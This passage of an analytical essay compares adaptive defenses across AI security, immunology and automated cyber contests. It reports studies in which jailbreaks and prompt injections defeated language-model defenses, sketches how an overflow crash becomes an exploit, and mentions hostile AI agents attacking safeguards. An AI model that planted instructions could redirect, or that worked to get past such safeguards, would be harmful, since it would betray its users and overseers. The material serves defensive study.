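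Athalye and colleagues applied this standard to nine defenses accepted by a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven of the nine kept the usual attack algorithms from finding inputs that fooled the classifier, but did not eliminate those inputs. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partly. One defense combined a new technique with an existing defense, and its developers reported 80% accuracy on altered images. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the accuracy of the existing defense alone.

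The two defenses that held up both trained their classifiers on attacks. The stronger one generated new attacks against its classifier throughout training, so attack and defense improved together, much as they would in Drexler's design competition. Even so, its classifier labeled only 47% of the altered images correctly, and this kind of training gives limited protection against other types of alteration.

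By 2020, nearly every published defense came with an adaptive test by its own developers, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defenses and got around all of them with simpler attacks than the developers had tried. The developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without redesigning it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each attack must be carefully tuned to the defense it targets. If that had remained true, a shortage of skilled people would have limited how many defenses attackers could break.

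### Twelve defenses for language models

Language models brought two new problems. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to provide help that its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against these problems in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Three add wording to the model's instructions, three train the model on examples of attacks, four put a separate filter around the model, and two depend on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The attacks came from reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, gradient methods borrowed from the work on images, and more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

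According to the original evaluations, attackers almost never succeeded against most of the defenses. Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Their new search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, from the originally reported 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, failed in every test.

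The table gives their results for defenses added to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles messages, files and travel bookings. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defense added | Success of a stored attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries, when it succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
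| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard did best, but it also stopped the agent from finishing many of its ordinary tasks. Results on stored attacks were even more misleading for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. With no added defense, it resisted the stored attack every time, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

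People did better than the search. Of 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. But individual submissions usually failed. On one task, the MELON defense cut the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. Even at 0.4%, 500 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success if they are independent, and attackers can share whatever works. The submission rates are rough, since some other defenses had higher ones than no defense at all.

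Several features of the study favored the attackers. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attackers had ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defense, not how much work it would take. They mostly tested defenses one at a time, although MetaSecAlign and PIGuard together still let 64% of attacks succeed. The attackers also faced no penalty for failed attempts, whereas a real company might close their accounts.

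Attacks often succeeded without needing the large budgets. Across all the models and defenses on AgentDojo, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) allowed only ten rounds of queries and still averaged about 92% success across 21 defense setups for web agents. Their attackers knew how each defense worked but couldn't see its weights. Successful attacks also worked on other agents without changes.

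A company should therefore expect a fixed machine-learned filter to fail against a determined attacker who can query it freely. That access depends on the company as well as the filter.

### Safeguards that took longer to break

The best safeguards at AI companies have withstood attacks for much longer than the defenses in these studies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found ways around every system it tested, Computer Weekly reported. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a single method that works on most harmful questions in a subject) rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

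Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a safeguard in which separate AI models screen conversations for help with biological, chemical and other weapons. Developers train these classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, only one attack fully succeeded in more than 3,700 hours of human testing. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated attack that beat this safeguard and one of OpenAI's. The attack cost a few hundred dollars per safeguard but took hundreds of thousands of queries. AISI urged companies to monitor for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

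Such monitoring is much more useful against a long search than a short one. Suppose each failed query carries a one-in-1,000 risk of getting the attacker's account closed. After 20 failures, the account is still open 98% of the time, but after 10,000 it has almost certainly been closed. A classifier that makes attackers try thousands of times can give the company a good chance to catch them, even if the classifier would eventually fail. The company also has to recognize when several accounts belong to the same attacker, and the protection disappears if attackers can practice on their own copy of the classifier.

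Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how Anthropic improved its system. They counted a serious flaw whenever an attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They found 13 such flaws in the earlier system, including four where the attack worked on all eight questions, and then tested three newer designs.

| Version | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Relative computing cost |
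| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier system | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

In the final version, a check that takes very little compute reads the protected model's internal activity and sends the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system refused only 0.05% of real queries. In about 1,736 hours of testing, testers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak.

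One flaw is too few to tell how much better the final version is. At the earlier system's rate, testers would have expected 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer versions together had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate, which is somewhat stronger evidence of improvement. The comparison is still rough because the versions guarded different models and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes between tests.

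Paid testers' failure to break a defense is also weak evidence that it would withstand stronger attackers. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the version with a small classifier followed by a larger one, but experts outside the bounty program found one using automated tools and a great deal of effort. An unbounded agent would have more automated tools and put in more effort.

These classifiers have an easier task than many defensive services would. They cover a few subjects in which almost nobody legitimately needs the most dangerous details, so they can block those details without refusing many ordinary requests. A prompt-injection filter, for example, has a harder task because it must separate malicious instructions from the huge variety of harmless ones in emails and web pages.

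### Defenses that learn from attacks

Each version of Anthropic's system stayed the same while people tested it, but the series of versions resembles a service that gets updated. Nasr and colleagues didn't test such a series. Their 12 defenses couldn't change while the attackers practiced, so a 90% success rate doesn't show how often an updated service would lose. That would depend partly on how quickly repairs reach its users.

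Anthropic took about a year to get from the first published version to the one in the 2026 paper. Other researchers are trying to reduce the delay to a single task. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives an AI agent a growing library of security rules without changing the agent's weights. After each task, another AI model, or a separate run of the same one, reads the full record and judges whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, the system turns that failure into a general rule about what to check and how to respond. Before later tasks, the system adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions.

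Le and colleagues compared fixed defenses with a learning defense, using two automated jailbreak methods that revise their attempts in response to the agent's answers. On the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the first method succeeded 98% of the time with no defense, 79.7% against the best fixed defense and 17.8% against the learning defense. For the second method, the success rates were 50%, 35.2% and 7.8%, respectively.

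General rules protected the agent better than memories of particular attacks. When the system only stored past successful attacks and reminded the agent of them, the first attack method still worked 42% of the time. Turning those records into rules cut the success rate to 28%, and grouping related rules under broader ones cut it to 17.8%.

The learning defense had a much smaller advantage on models that were already harder to attack. On Kimi K3, the first attack method succeeded 12.2% of the time against the best fixed defense and 10.4% of the time against the learning defense.

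In another test, Le and colleagues froze the library after the first 100 cases while the attacks continued. Over the whole run, attackers succeeded 13.4% of the time, compared with 9.4% when the library kept growing and 23.4% with no defense. Rules learned in the first 100 cases therefore accounted for about 70% of the growing library's improvement over no defense. The later attacks were probably similar to the earlier ones, but an agent trying to win would have a reason to make them different.

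The attack methods came from earlier publications, and nobody redesigned them to exploit the rule library. Tramèr and colleagues had criticized the same shortcut six years earlier. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their system may be less effective against attacks that differ substantially from past failures. The system also learns only from attacks that succeed, so it can't protect the first victim of a new attack.

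*CAITLYN* (2026) tested defenses against newly emerging prompt injections. Fixed defenses let 72.5% to 80% of them succeed. A version that revised itself cut that rate by about 40 percentage points, but nearly four in ten injections still succeeded.

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, had an AI model rewrite parts of the software around an agent after each failure. Fixed attacks not seen during learning succeeded against the rewritten software 1% to 15.4% of the time, depending on the type of attack, and against handmade defenses 13% to 66% of the time. The rewritten software also did better than the handmade defenses against two adaptive attack methods.

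Learning also gives attackers a new target. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when a system rewrites itself, an attack whose effects would have ended with the session can change the system permanently. For example, criminals might teach an email filter to treat a certain kind of malicious invoice as normal. Drexler prefers to build each new version centrally and test it before release, which would help prevent this but make the defense slower to respond.

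A learning defense can also become too strict without anyone attacking it. In one of Le and colleagues' tests, the learned rules raised the refusal rate for legitimate tasks from zero to 5.1%. An attacker who wants to disrupt a company might try to make its defense learn such rules.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out defenses in which the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that nothing in the text can add a new action. Attacks on these systems were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios selected for the study. Such an agent, asked to summarize the day's email, can read messages and write a summary, but it can't send money, whatever the messages contain. A malicious message might still make the summary false.

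Like a daily limit on bank transfers, this defense works without having to recognize the attack, so the failures of machine-learned filters are weak evidence against it. But it suits only some tasks, as Nasr and colleagues point out. An agent can't plan all its actions in advance if it has to read a message to find out what its user needs.

Le and colleagues measured how much such restrictions can reduce an agent's usefulness when they tested DRIFT, a defense that constrains an agent's use of tools and isolates untrusted text. On the AgentDojo benchmark, DRIFT reduced the success rate of stored prompt injections from 49% to 3.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 90% to 87%. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, it reduced the injection success rate from 33% to 2%, but task completion fell from 73% to 28%. Few companies would accept that loss for everyday work, but they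 might for an agent that controls a power station, where the agent needs few actions and a wrong one could do great damage.

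## How do living hosts survive parasites that evolve faster than they do?

Vertebrates have relied for roughly 500 million years on a defense that learns from attacks by parasites, a term biologists often use broadly to include harmful bacteria, viruses and fungi. These parasites evolve much faster than vertebrates do. Bacteria that divide once an hour go through more than 200,000 generations in the roughly 25 years of one human generation. If people could resist a new infection only by evolving new genes, they could not keep up.

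### A fixed purpose with open-ended responses

The adaptive immune system makes up for the host's slow evolution by running a kind of evolution inside the body. Its main cells, called lymphocytes, carry receptors, which are proteins that stick to molecules of a particular shape. B cells, one type of lymphocyte, also release their receptors into the blood as antibodies, which block invaders or mark them for destruction. T cells, another type, kill infected cells and help direct the rest of the response.

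Humans have only about 20,000 genes for making proteins, far too few to have a separate receptor gene for every possible invader. Instead, each developing B cell assembles its own receptor genes from randomly chosen segments. The receptor has two kinds of chain. For one, the cell picks a segment from each of three groups, which contain about 40, 23 and 6 segments, giving 5,520 combinations. The other chain has about 320 combinations, so together they give about 1.8 million. The cell also adds and removes DNA letters at random where the segments join, which raises the number of possible receptors to 100 billion or more.

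Some lymphocytes with these random receptors would attack the body itself. As lymphocytes mature, they are exposed to the body's own molecules, and most of those that bind too strongly die or rebuild their receptors. The screening misses some, which contributes to autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes. Together, the surviving cells can recognize a vast range of foreign molecules, including synthetic chemicals not found in nature.

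Each invader matches very few of these cells, but those few start to multiply. A hundred cells that divide three times a day become more than three million in five days. As B cells multiply, they mutate their receptor genes at about a million times the normal rate, and the cells whose receptors bind best get the most help to survive. After several rounds, the antibodies bind much more tightly than the first ones. Some of the cells live on for years or decades as memory cells, so the response is faster and stronger if the same invader returns.

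Similarly, an updated service keeps the same task but can change its responses to meet attacks that nobody foresaw. But the first adaptive immune response to a new invader takes a week or more, and until then the body depends on innate immunity, whose inherited receptors detect features that many microbes share. Innate immunity also provides signals that lymphocytes need before they can respond.

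Some parasites change faster than even this system can follow. The trypanosomes that cause sleeping sickness have more than a thousand genes and gene fragments for their protein coats, and each cell has one coat at a time. By the time antibodies have cleared most of the population, a few cells have switched to a new coat, and the infection continues. Without treatment it is usually fatal.

### How bacteria remember viruses

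Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and many bacteria resist them with a defense called CRISPR. When a phage injects its DNA, the bacterium may cut out a piece about 30 letters long and store it in its own genome, next to pieces from earlier attacks. It then copies the stored pieces into short strands of RNA, which guide a protein to cut any matching DNA that enters the cell. In the best-known versions, the protein cuts only if a short marker sits beside the match. The stored pieces lack that marker, so the protein doesn't cut them.

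A bacterium's descendants inherit the archive because it is part of the genome, whereas a person's memory cells die with the person. But the records are very specific, so a mutation in a single letter of a phage's genome can sometimes let it escape. Some phages also carry proteins that disable the cutting protein.

CRISPR works much better when neighboring bacteria have stored different pieces of phage DNA. In 2016, Stineke van Houte and her colleagues exposed bacterial populations to phages. When every bacterium carried the same stored piece, the phages often evolved a way past it. When the population contained dozens of different pieces, the phages died out, because a mutation that defeated one bacterium's defense was useless against the others. A society whose defensive services all run on one AI model has the same weakness as the uniform population, because an attack that gets past one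 service could get past the rest.

### The Red Queen

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued from the fossil record that a group of organisms, such as a genus, is about as likely to die out when it is old as when it is young. He explained this by suggesting that every species has to keep adapting just to maintain its chances of survival, because its rivals, predators and parasites keep improving too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

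Biologists later used the idea to explain why most animals and plants have sex. Producing males can reduce a species' potential offspring by up to half, a loss that asexual reproduction avoids. But as *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites* explains, parasites do the most damage to whichever host genotypes are common, and sex keeps producing new genotypes. If nine hosts in ten share the same weakness, parasites that exploit it will spread. Hosts without it then become more common, and the parasites adapt to them in turn.

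This is hard to watch in nature because it takes many generations. *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues, 2007) avoided the problem by using mud from a Belgian pond. Water fleas lay eggs that can lie dormant for decades, and a bacterium that infects the fleas leaves durable spores. Decaestecker and colleagues took two sediment cores, going back as far as 39 years, and cut them into slices that each covered two to four years. They hatched water fleas from the eggs and exposed them to parasites from the same slice, the slice below and the slice above.

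Parasites from the water fleas' own time infected 65% of them on average, compared with 55% for parasites from the past and 57% for parasites from the future. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones at 10 of the 13 depths compared and better than future ones at 11, but the overall effect only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.05). It was clearer in the first core, where the researchers had three parasite samples per slice, and was not significant in the second, where they had one.

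Future parasites did no better than past ones, so the parasites seem to have evolved in cycles, gaining one ability and losing another. In some laboratory experiments with bacteria and phages, however, later phages infected better than earlier ones. Even in the pond, the water fleas didn't fully keep up. Their average infection rate stayed level over the decades, but each infection reduced a water flea's fertility by an increasing amount.

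*Running with the Red Queen* (Morran, Schmidt and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea under controlled conditions, using a tiny worm and a bacterium that can kill it within a day. The worms normally fertilize themselves but can also mate with males. The researchers prepared five populations that could only self-fertilize, five that could only mate, and five that could do either. Every population then spent 30 generations with no bacteria, with a fixed strain, or with bacteria that could evolve. To keep the evolving bacteria dangerous, the researchers bred only bacteria taken from worms that had died within 24 hours.

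All the self-fertilizing worm populations that faced evolving bacteria went extinct within 20 generations. No self-fertilizing population died out when the bacteria did not evolve, and every population that could mate survived. After ten generations, the evolving bacteria were killing more than three times as many of the self-fertilizing worms as at the start. The death rate stayed level among worms that could either mate or self-fertilize, and it fell among worms that had to mate.

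In the worm populations that could either mate or self-fertilize, the rate of mating rose from 20% to over 70% within eight generations, whether or not the bacteria could evolve. Against the fixed strain, the rate then returned to normal, because the worms had adapted and the benefits of extra variety no longer outweighed its drawbacks. The rate stayed high against evolving bacteria. Those worms would have fared much worse if they had stopped, so a defense that keeps changing after it has beaten every known attack may be less wasteful than it looks.

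The result doesn't hold for every parasite. *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing* (Masri, Schulte and colleagues, 2013) reports that the same species of worm, evolving with a different bacterium, ended up with fewer males, and that the males were worse at resisting it. *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing* (Slowinski, Cho and colleagues, 2023) notes that theory predicts the effect only for very harmful parasites.

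### When the host loses

Many hosts don't keep up. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin through which frogs and other amphibians take in water and salts. A heavy infection upsets the balance of salts in the blood until the heart stops. The fungus probably came from East Asia, and the international trade in amphibians helped spread it.

*Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* cites a 2019 global assessment by Ben Scheele and his colleagues, which linked the fungus to declines in at least 500 species, 90 of them extinct. They found signs of recovery in only 12% of the species that had declined. Researchers had tested 2,525 of the more than 8,400 known amphibian species and found the fungus in 1,375.

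These counts depend partly on inference, since many frogs disappeared before anyone tested them. Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011), in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, found that the disease had been confirmed in only 14% of the species then listed as threatened by it. The fungus has almost certainly driven some species extinct, but the counts could be far from correct.

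Frogs have adaptive immune systems, with lymphocytes and antibodies much like those of mammals. The chytrid fungus releases substances that disable lymphocytes, so it attacks the defense as well as the skin. It can also survive without any one host species. A parasite with a single host species usually becomes rarer as it kills its hosts, because it has trouble finding new ones. The chytrid can live on tolerant species, such as the American bullfrog, and keep infecting the last members of a vulnerable one. Keepers can cure captive frogs with antifungal baths, but they can't treat a whole rainforest this way.

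The American chestnut met a similar fate. An Asian fungus, noticed in New York in 1904, killed up to four billion trees in about 50 years. It can also live on oaks without doing them much harm. Many chestnut roots survive, but the fungus usually kills their new shoots before they can reproduce. Chinese chestnuts, whose ancestors lived with the fungus for a long time, are fairly resistant. The American trees might have evolved resistance too if the fungus had spread over thousands of years.

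On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, a disease may have driven the native Maclear's rat extinct in less than ten years. Black rats came ashore from a ship in 1899, and Maclear's rat was gone by 1908. Museum specimens collected after the black rats arrived contain DNA from a flea-borne trypanosome, while the few earlier ones that researchers tested do not.

### Bacteria in the mirror

All these hosts had defenses that could recognize their attackers' molecules. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet, might evade that recognition altogether. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed.

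In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of the 38 scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had been skeptical of the danger at first. The group thought the ability to make such bacteria was at least a decade away. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate that it is ten to 30 years away.

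Mirror bacteria would be a new attack class for nearly every part of the immune system. Innate receptors would mostly fail to bind them, and so might never signal an infection. Random receptors on lymphocytes could bind mirror molecules in principle, but the body normally has to cut an invader's proteins into pieces and display them to T cells, and its enzymes can't easily cut mirror proteins. Phages couldn't infect mirror bacteria either, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria couldn't digest them. The bacteria could still grow on nutrients that have no handedness, which are found in soil, water and living bodies.

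Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain that the damage depends on how the impaired parts of immunity are connected. If the parts work in parallel, the healthy ones can partly compensate for the impaired ones. If they work in series, one broken step can disable everything after it. If four steps in a series each worked half as well as usual, only about 6% of the response would remain. Cooper and Sweere compare this to people born unable to display pieces of invaders to T cells, at least 40% of whom die despite aggressive treatment.

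Some antibiotics have no handedness and should still work against mirror bacteria, but doctors normally rely on the patient's immune system to clear the bacteria that remain. Treating the environment looks nearly hopeless. The bacteria would also start adapting before their natural predators did. Any mutant that could use the nutrients around it would do better from the first day, while predators would gain little from digesting mirror cells until those cells were common.

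Critics of the warning have disputed the timing and the biology. Zhu (2025), a chemist who works on mirror molecules, wrote in *Nature* that limits on basic research would be premature. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary living cell from its parts. He also suggested that a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins, because the sugars on its surface vary more in handedness.

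Uzoigwe (2025), in *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes*, goes much further and argues that mirror bacteria would barely be able to live. One reason he gives is that their reversed energy-producing enzyme would run backward and use up fuel. That is probably wrong, because the enzyme would be like a mirror-image water wheel, which turns the other way but is still driven by falling water. His point about complement, a group of blood proteins that attack microbes, is more serious, since some of these proteins attach to surfaces regardless of handedness. AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, notes that the scientists who issued the warning had also mentioned this.

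Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, cite some direct evidence that the immune system can respond to mirror-image molecules. The anthrax bacterium naturally coats itself in a chain of right-handed amino acids, and a vaccine based on that coat made mice produce antibodies. They conclude that the immune system is "not completely defenseless" but that relying on this kind of response for survival is "likely not ideal". They still think the risks of making mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

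### How far does the comparison go?

Evolution can't plan, which protects hosts from many possible attacks. A parasite's lineage has to survive every intermediate step toward a new ability. Adamala and colleagues point out that natural bacteria could never evolve into mirror bacteria, because they would have to reverse all their molecules at once. A laboratory doesn't need each intermediate step to survive, and neither would an intelligent agent, which could work for years on something that is useless until finished.

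Natural parasites are also often limited by their need for living hosts. In 1950, Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Strains that killed more slowly soon took over, because an infected rabbit that lived longer could infect more rabbits. The rabbits also evolved resistance. A strain that killed about 90% of ordinary rabbits killed only about 25% of those from an area that had been through several epidemics.

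Not all parasites show this restraint. According to *A common multi-host parasite shows genetic structuring*, the water fleas' bacterium spreads only when its host dies and decays, and its spores can survive in the mud for decades. An AI agent might need power stations and factories, at least for a while, but it wouldn't need its victims alive to reproduce.

The rabbits also recovered only after losses that no human defender would accept. A small minority happened to be resistant, and the rest died. Companies can learn from one another's break-ins in a somewhat similar way, provided that most break-ins are survivable. Humanity as a whole could not recover this way from a fatal attack, such as the worst engineered pandemic, because there is no other humanity to replace it.

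Engineered defenders have an advantage over living hosts because they can share repairs quickly. A frog that recovers from an infection can't pass its lymphocytes to other frogs, while a software company can send a repair to millions of machines within hours. As the CrowdStrike failure showed, it can send a mistake just as quickly. Vaccines let humans share protection too, but more slowly. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and manufacturing it took until December.

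People can also prepare for an attack that has never happened, which natural selection can't do. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes a way to detect mirror organisms with polarized light, years before anyone could make one. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on preventing anyone from creating mirror bacteria and treats countermeasures only as a limited backup.

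### Computer immune systems

In 1994, the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues described a program modeled directly on the immune system. It generates random detectors, discards any that match a computer's normal files or activity, and uses the rest to watch for changes. It can detect a virus nobody has seen before because it needs examples only of what is normal.

Two years later, Forrest's group applied the idea of a bodily "self" to running programs. A program constantly makes requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data. The researchers recorded which short sequences of requests each program normally makes, and treated unfamiliar sequences as a sign of a break-in. A later version slowed a program down in proportion to how strangely it behaved, which gave defenders time to respond.

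In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto got around this kind of defense by padding an existing exploit with harmless requests until every short sequence looked normal. The intrusion still worked. No detector can catch such an attack if all the behavior it monitors also occurs in ordinary use. Some parasites evolved the same trick long before, coating themselves in molecules from their hosts.

Random detectors never became a standard security tool, but other ideas from the research program came into wide use. Many companies now run software that watches for unusual behavior, though it mostly relies on statistics, machine learning and rules that people write. IBM built a "digital immune system" that collected suspicious files from customers' computers, analyzed them automatically and sent out a remedy. Modern antivirus companies do much the same.

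Forrest's most widely used idea may be diversity. In 1997, her group proposed that computers running the same software should differ in ways their users wouldn't notice, such as where they store things in memory, so that an exploit written for one would fail on another. All the major operating systems now randomize their memory layout. This makes attacks harder, but attackers have often found ways to discover the layout. Researchers built KAISER to prevent that, and it turned out to stop Meltdown too.

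## Who wins when automated attackers and defenders are tested against each other?

Programs can adapt to each other in an afternoon, while hosts and parasites take generations. Since 2016, researchers have run several contests in which automated systems find flaws in software, repair them and sometimes attack each other. These contests are small versions of the design competition that Drexler wants to hold between superintelligent red and blue teams.

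### The Cyber Grand Challenge

On August 4, 2016, DARPA held a hacking tournament in Las Vegas for machines only. More than 100 teams had entered, and seven systems reached the final. Each system defended its own copies of 82 programs and attacked its rivals' copies. The final took about nine hours and 96 rounds, according to the event's archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. DARPA made the task easier by running the programs on a special operating system that gave them only seven functions to call, compared with more than 300 in Linux.

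*Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes how a system found and used flaws in programs. The system started with fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing tends to get stuck when a program requires one exact value, such as a password, so the system then used symbolic execution, a slower method that treats the input as an unknown and solves equations to find a value that passes the check.

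To see how a crash becomes an exploit, suppose a program sets aside 20 bytes for a user's name, and the next four bytes in memory hold the address where it continues after greeting the user. A longer name overwrites that address, and the program crashes. The system uses symbolic execution to find that bytes 21 to 24 of the input determine where the program goes next. It then solves for an input whose first 20 bytes are attack code and whose next four bytes point to that code.

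Mechanical Phish's patches were less precise and hardened each program in general ways. For example, they encrypted the return address so that an attacker who overwrote it could not direct the program to a useful address. Because the rules let rivals download its patches, Mechanical Phish also put traps in them. One trap could freeze a common analysis tool, and it froze the organizers' display during the final. Another was a back door that Mechanical Phish could use against a rival that copied the patch.

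Each program earned its defender a score every round:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the program or slowed it down. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals the system successfully attacked through that program. A system that did nothing therefore got 200 points per round for each program that no rival exploited and 100 for each one that a rival did exploit. A patch that secured a program but made it useless earned nothing. Every new patch also took the program offline for one round.

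Under these rules, a patch could lose more points than it saved. Suppose a program is in play for ten rounds, the minimum, and an early patch would protect it for the last eight. The patch loses 200 points to downtime and saves 800 if a rival would have exploited the program in all eight rounds, so it raises the expected score only if the chance of that is above one in four. Even the worst-hit system lost data through only 18 of the 82 programs, but Mechanical Phish's developers had assumed that rivals would exploit about 70% of them, so they had their system patch nearly everything.

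The mistake lost the system about 17,000 points through downtime alone, according to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017). The system made patches for 78 programs but had to withdraw 17, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much.

| Mechanical Phish's strategy | Score | Place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch nearly every program (what it did) | 254,452 | Third |
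| Never patch | 267,065 | Second |
| Patch only after launching its own exploit | 271,506 | First |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | Third |

The last three scores are estimates that assume the rivals would have behaved the same way. *The only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016) gave 258,500 points to a system that did nothing in a separate recount, which would also have placed it third.

The winner, Mayhem, came close to demonstrating this. It had exploited ten programs by the middle of the contest, when a fault stopped it from launching new attacks. It was mostly inactive after that and won with 270,042 points, less than half the possible total.

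Inactivity did so well because the attackers were weak. Mechanical Phish exploited more programs than any other system, but only 15 of the 82. A program full of flaws still counted as secure if none of the other six systems could exploit it. The results are little guide to how defenders would do against attackers that succeed most of the time, but they exposed a scoring problem that affects every defensive service, which is that a defender who patches too eagerly can do more damage than the attacker would have done.

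Mayhem then played against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference, under nearly the same rules. It came last with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, though it was ahead of some human teams at times, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), which organized the contest. Mechanical Phish did better by working with its developers' own team, which had qualified. It used the inputs the team gave each program as starting points for its search. By Shoshitaishvili and colleagues' count, it produced more than half of the vulnerabilities that the combined team found.

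### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next such contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software, including tools for transferring data, reading PDF files and handling medical images. The organizers planted 63 flaws in the software. They modeled most of these on past flaws but wrote them from scratch so that AI models could not have memorized the answers. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each system had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models.

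A system could earn up to two points for showing that it had found a flaw, which it did by submitting an input that triggered the flaw. A patch earned up to six points because patches are more useful to the software's maintainers. Systems earned less for late answers and lost points for frequent wrong ones.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), compared with 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. A flaw counts toward these totals if at least one system found or patched it. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

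The average cost was about $152 per task, but a task could be as small as judging whether a bug report was correct. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the seven systems spent about $359,000 in total. That is roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, but much of the money paid for the systems to do the same work. A single reliable system should cost less per flaw, though it would probably miss some that the others caught.

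The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had access to the full competition records, counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. Project maintainers had independently found at least one of them, but the rest show that automated defenders can discover unplanted weaknesses in widely used code as well as planted ones.

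A patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI agents, along with inputs that triggered them, and had people check the resulting patches. Of the patches that passed the automatic tests, 38% from one agent and 46% from the other were faulty. Some hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without fixing its cause. Others closed one route to the flaw but left another open, and one changed the colors at the edges of images.

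About 84% and 79% of the patches from the two highest-placed systems were judged correct, compared with less than a third for each of two other finalists. An organization that installed such patches automatically would replace some of its known flaws with unknown ones.

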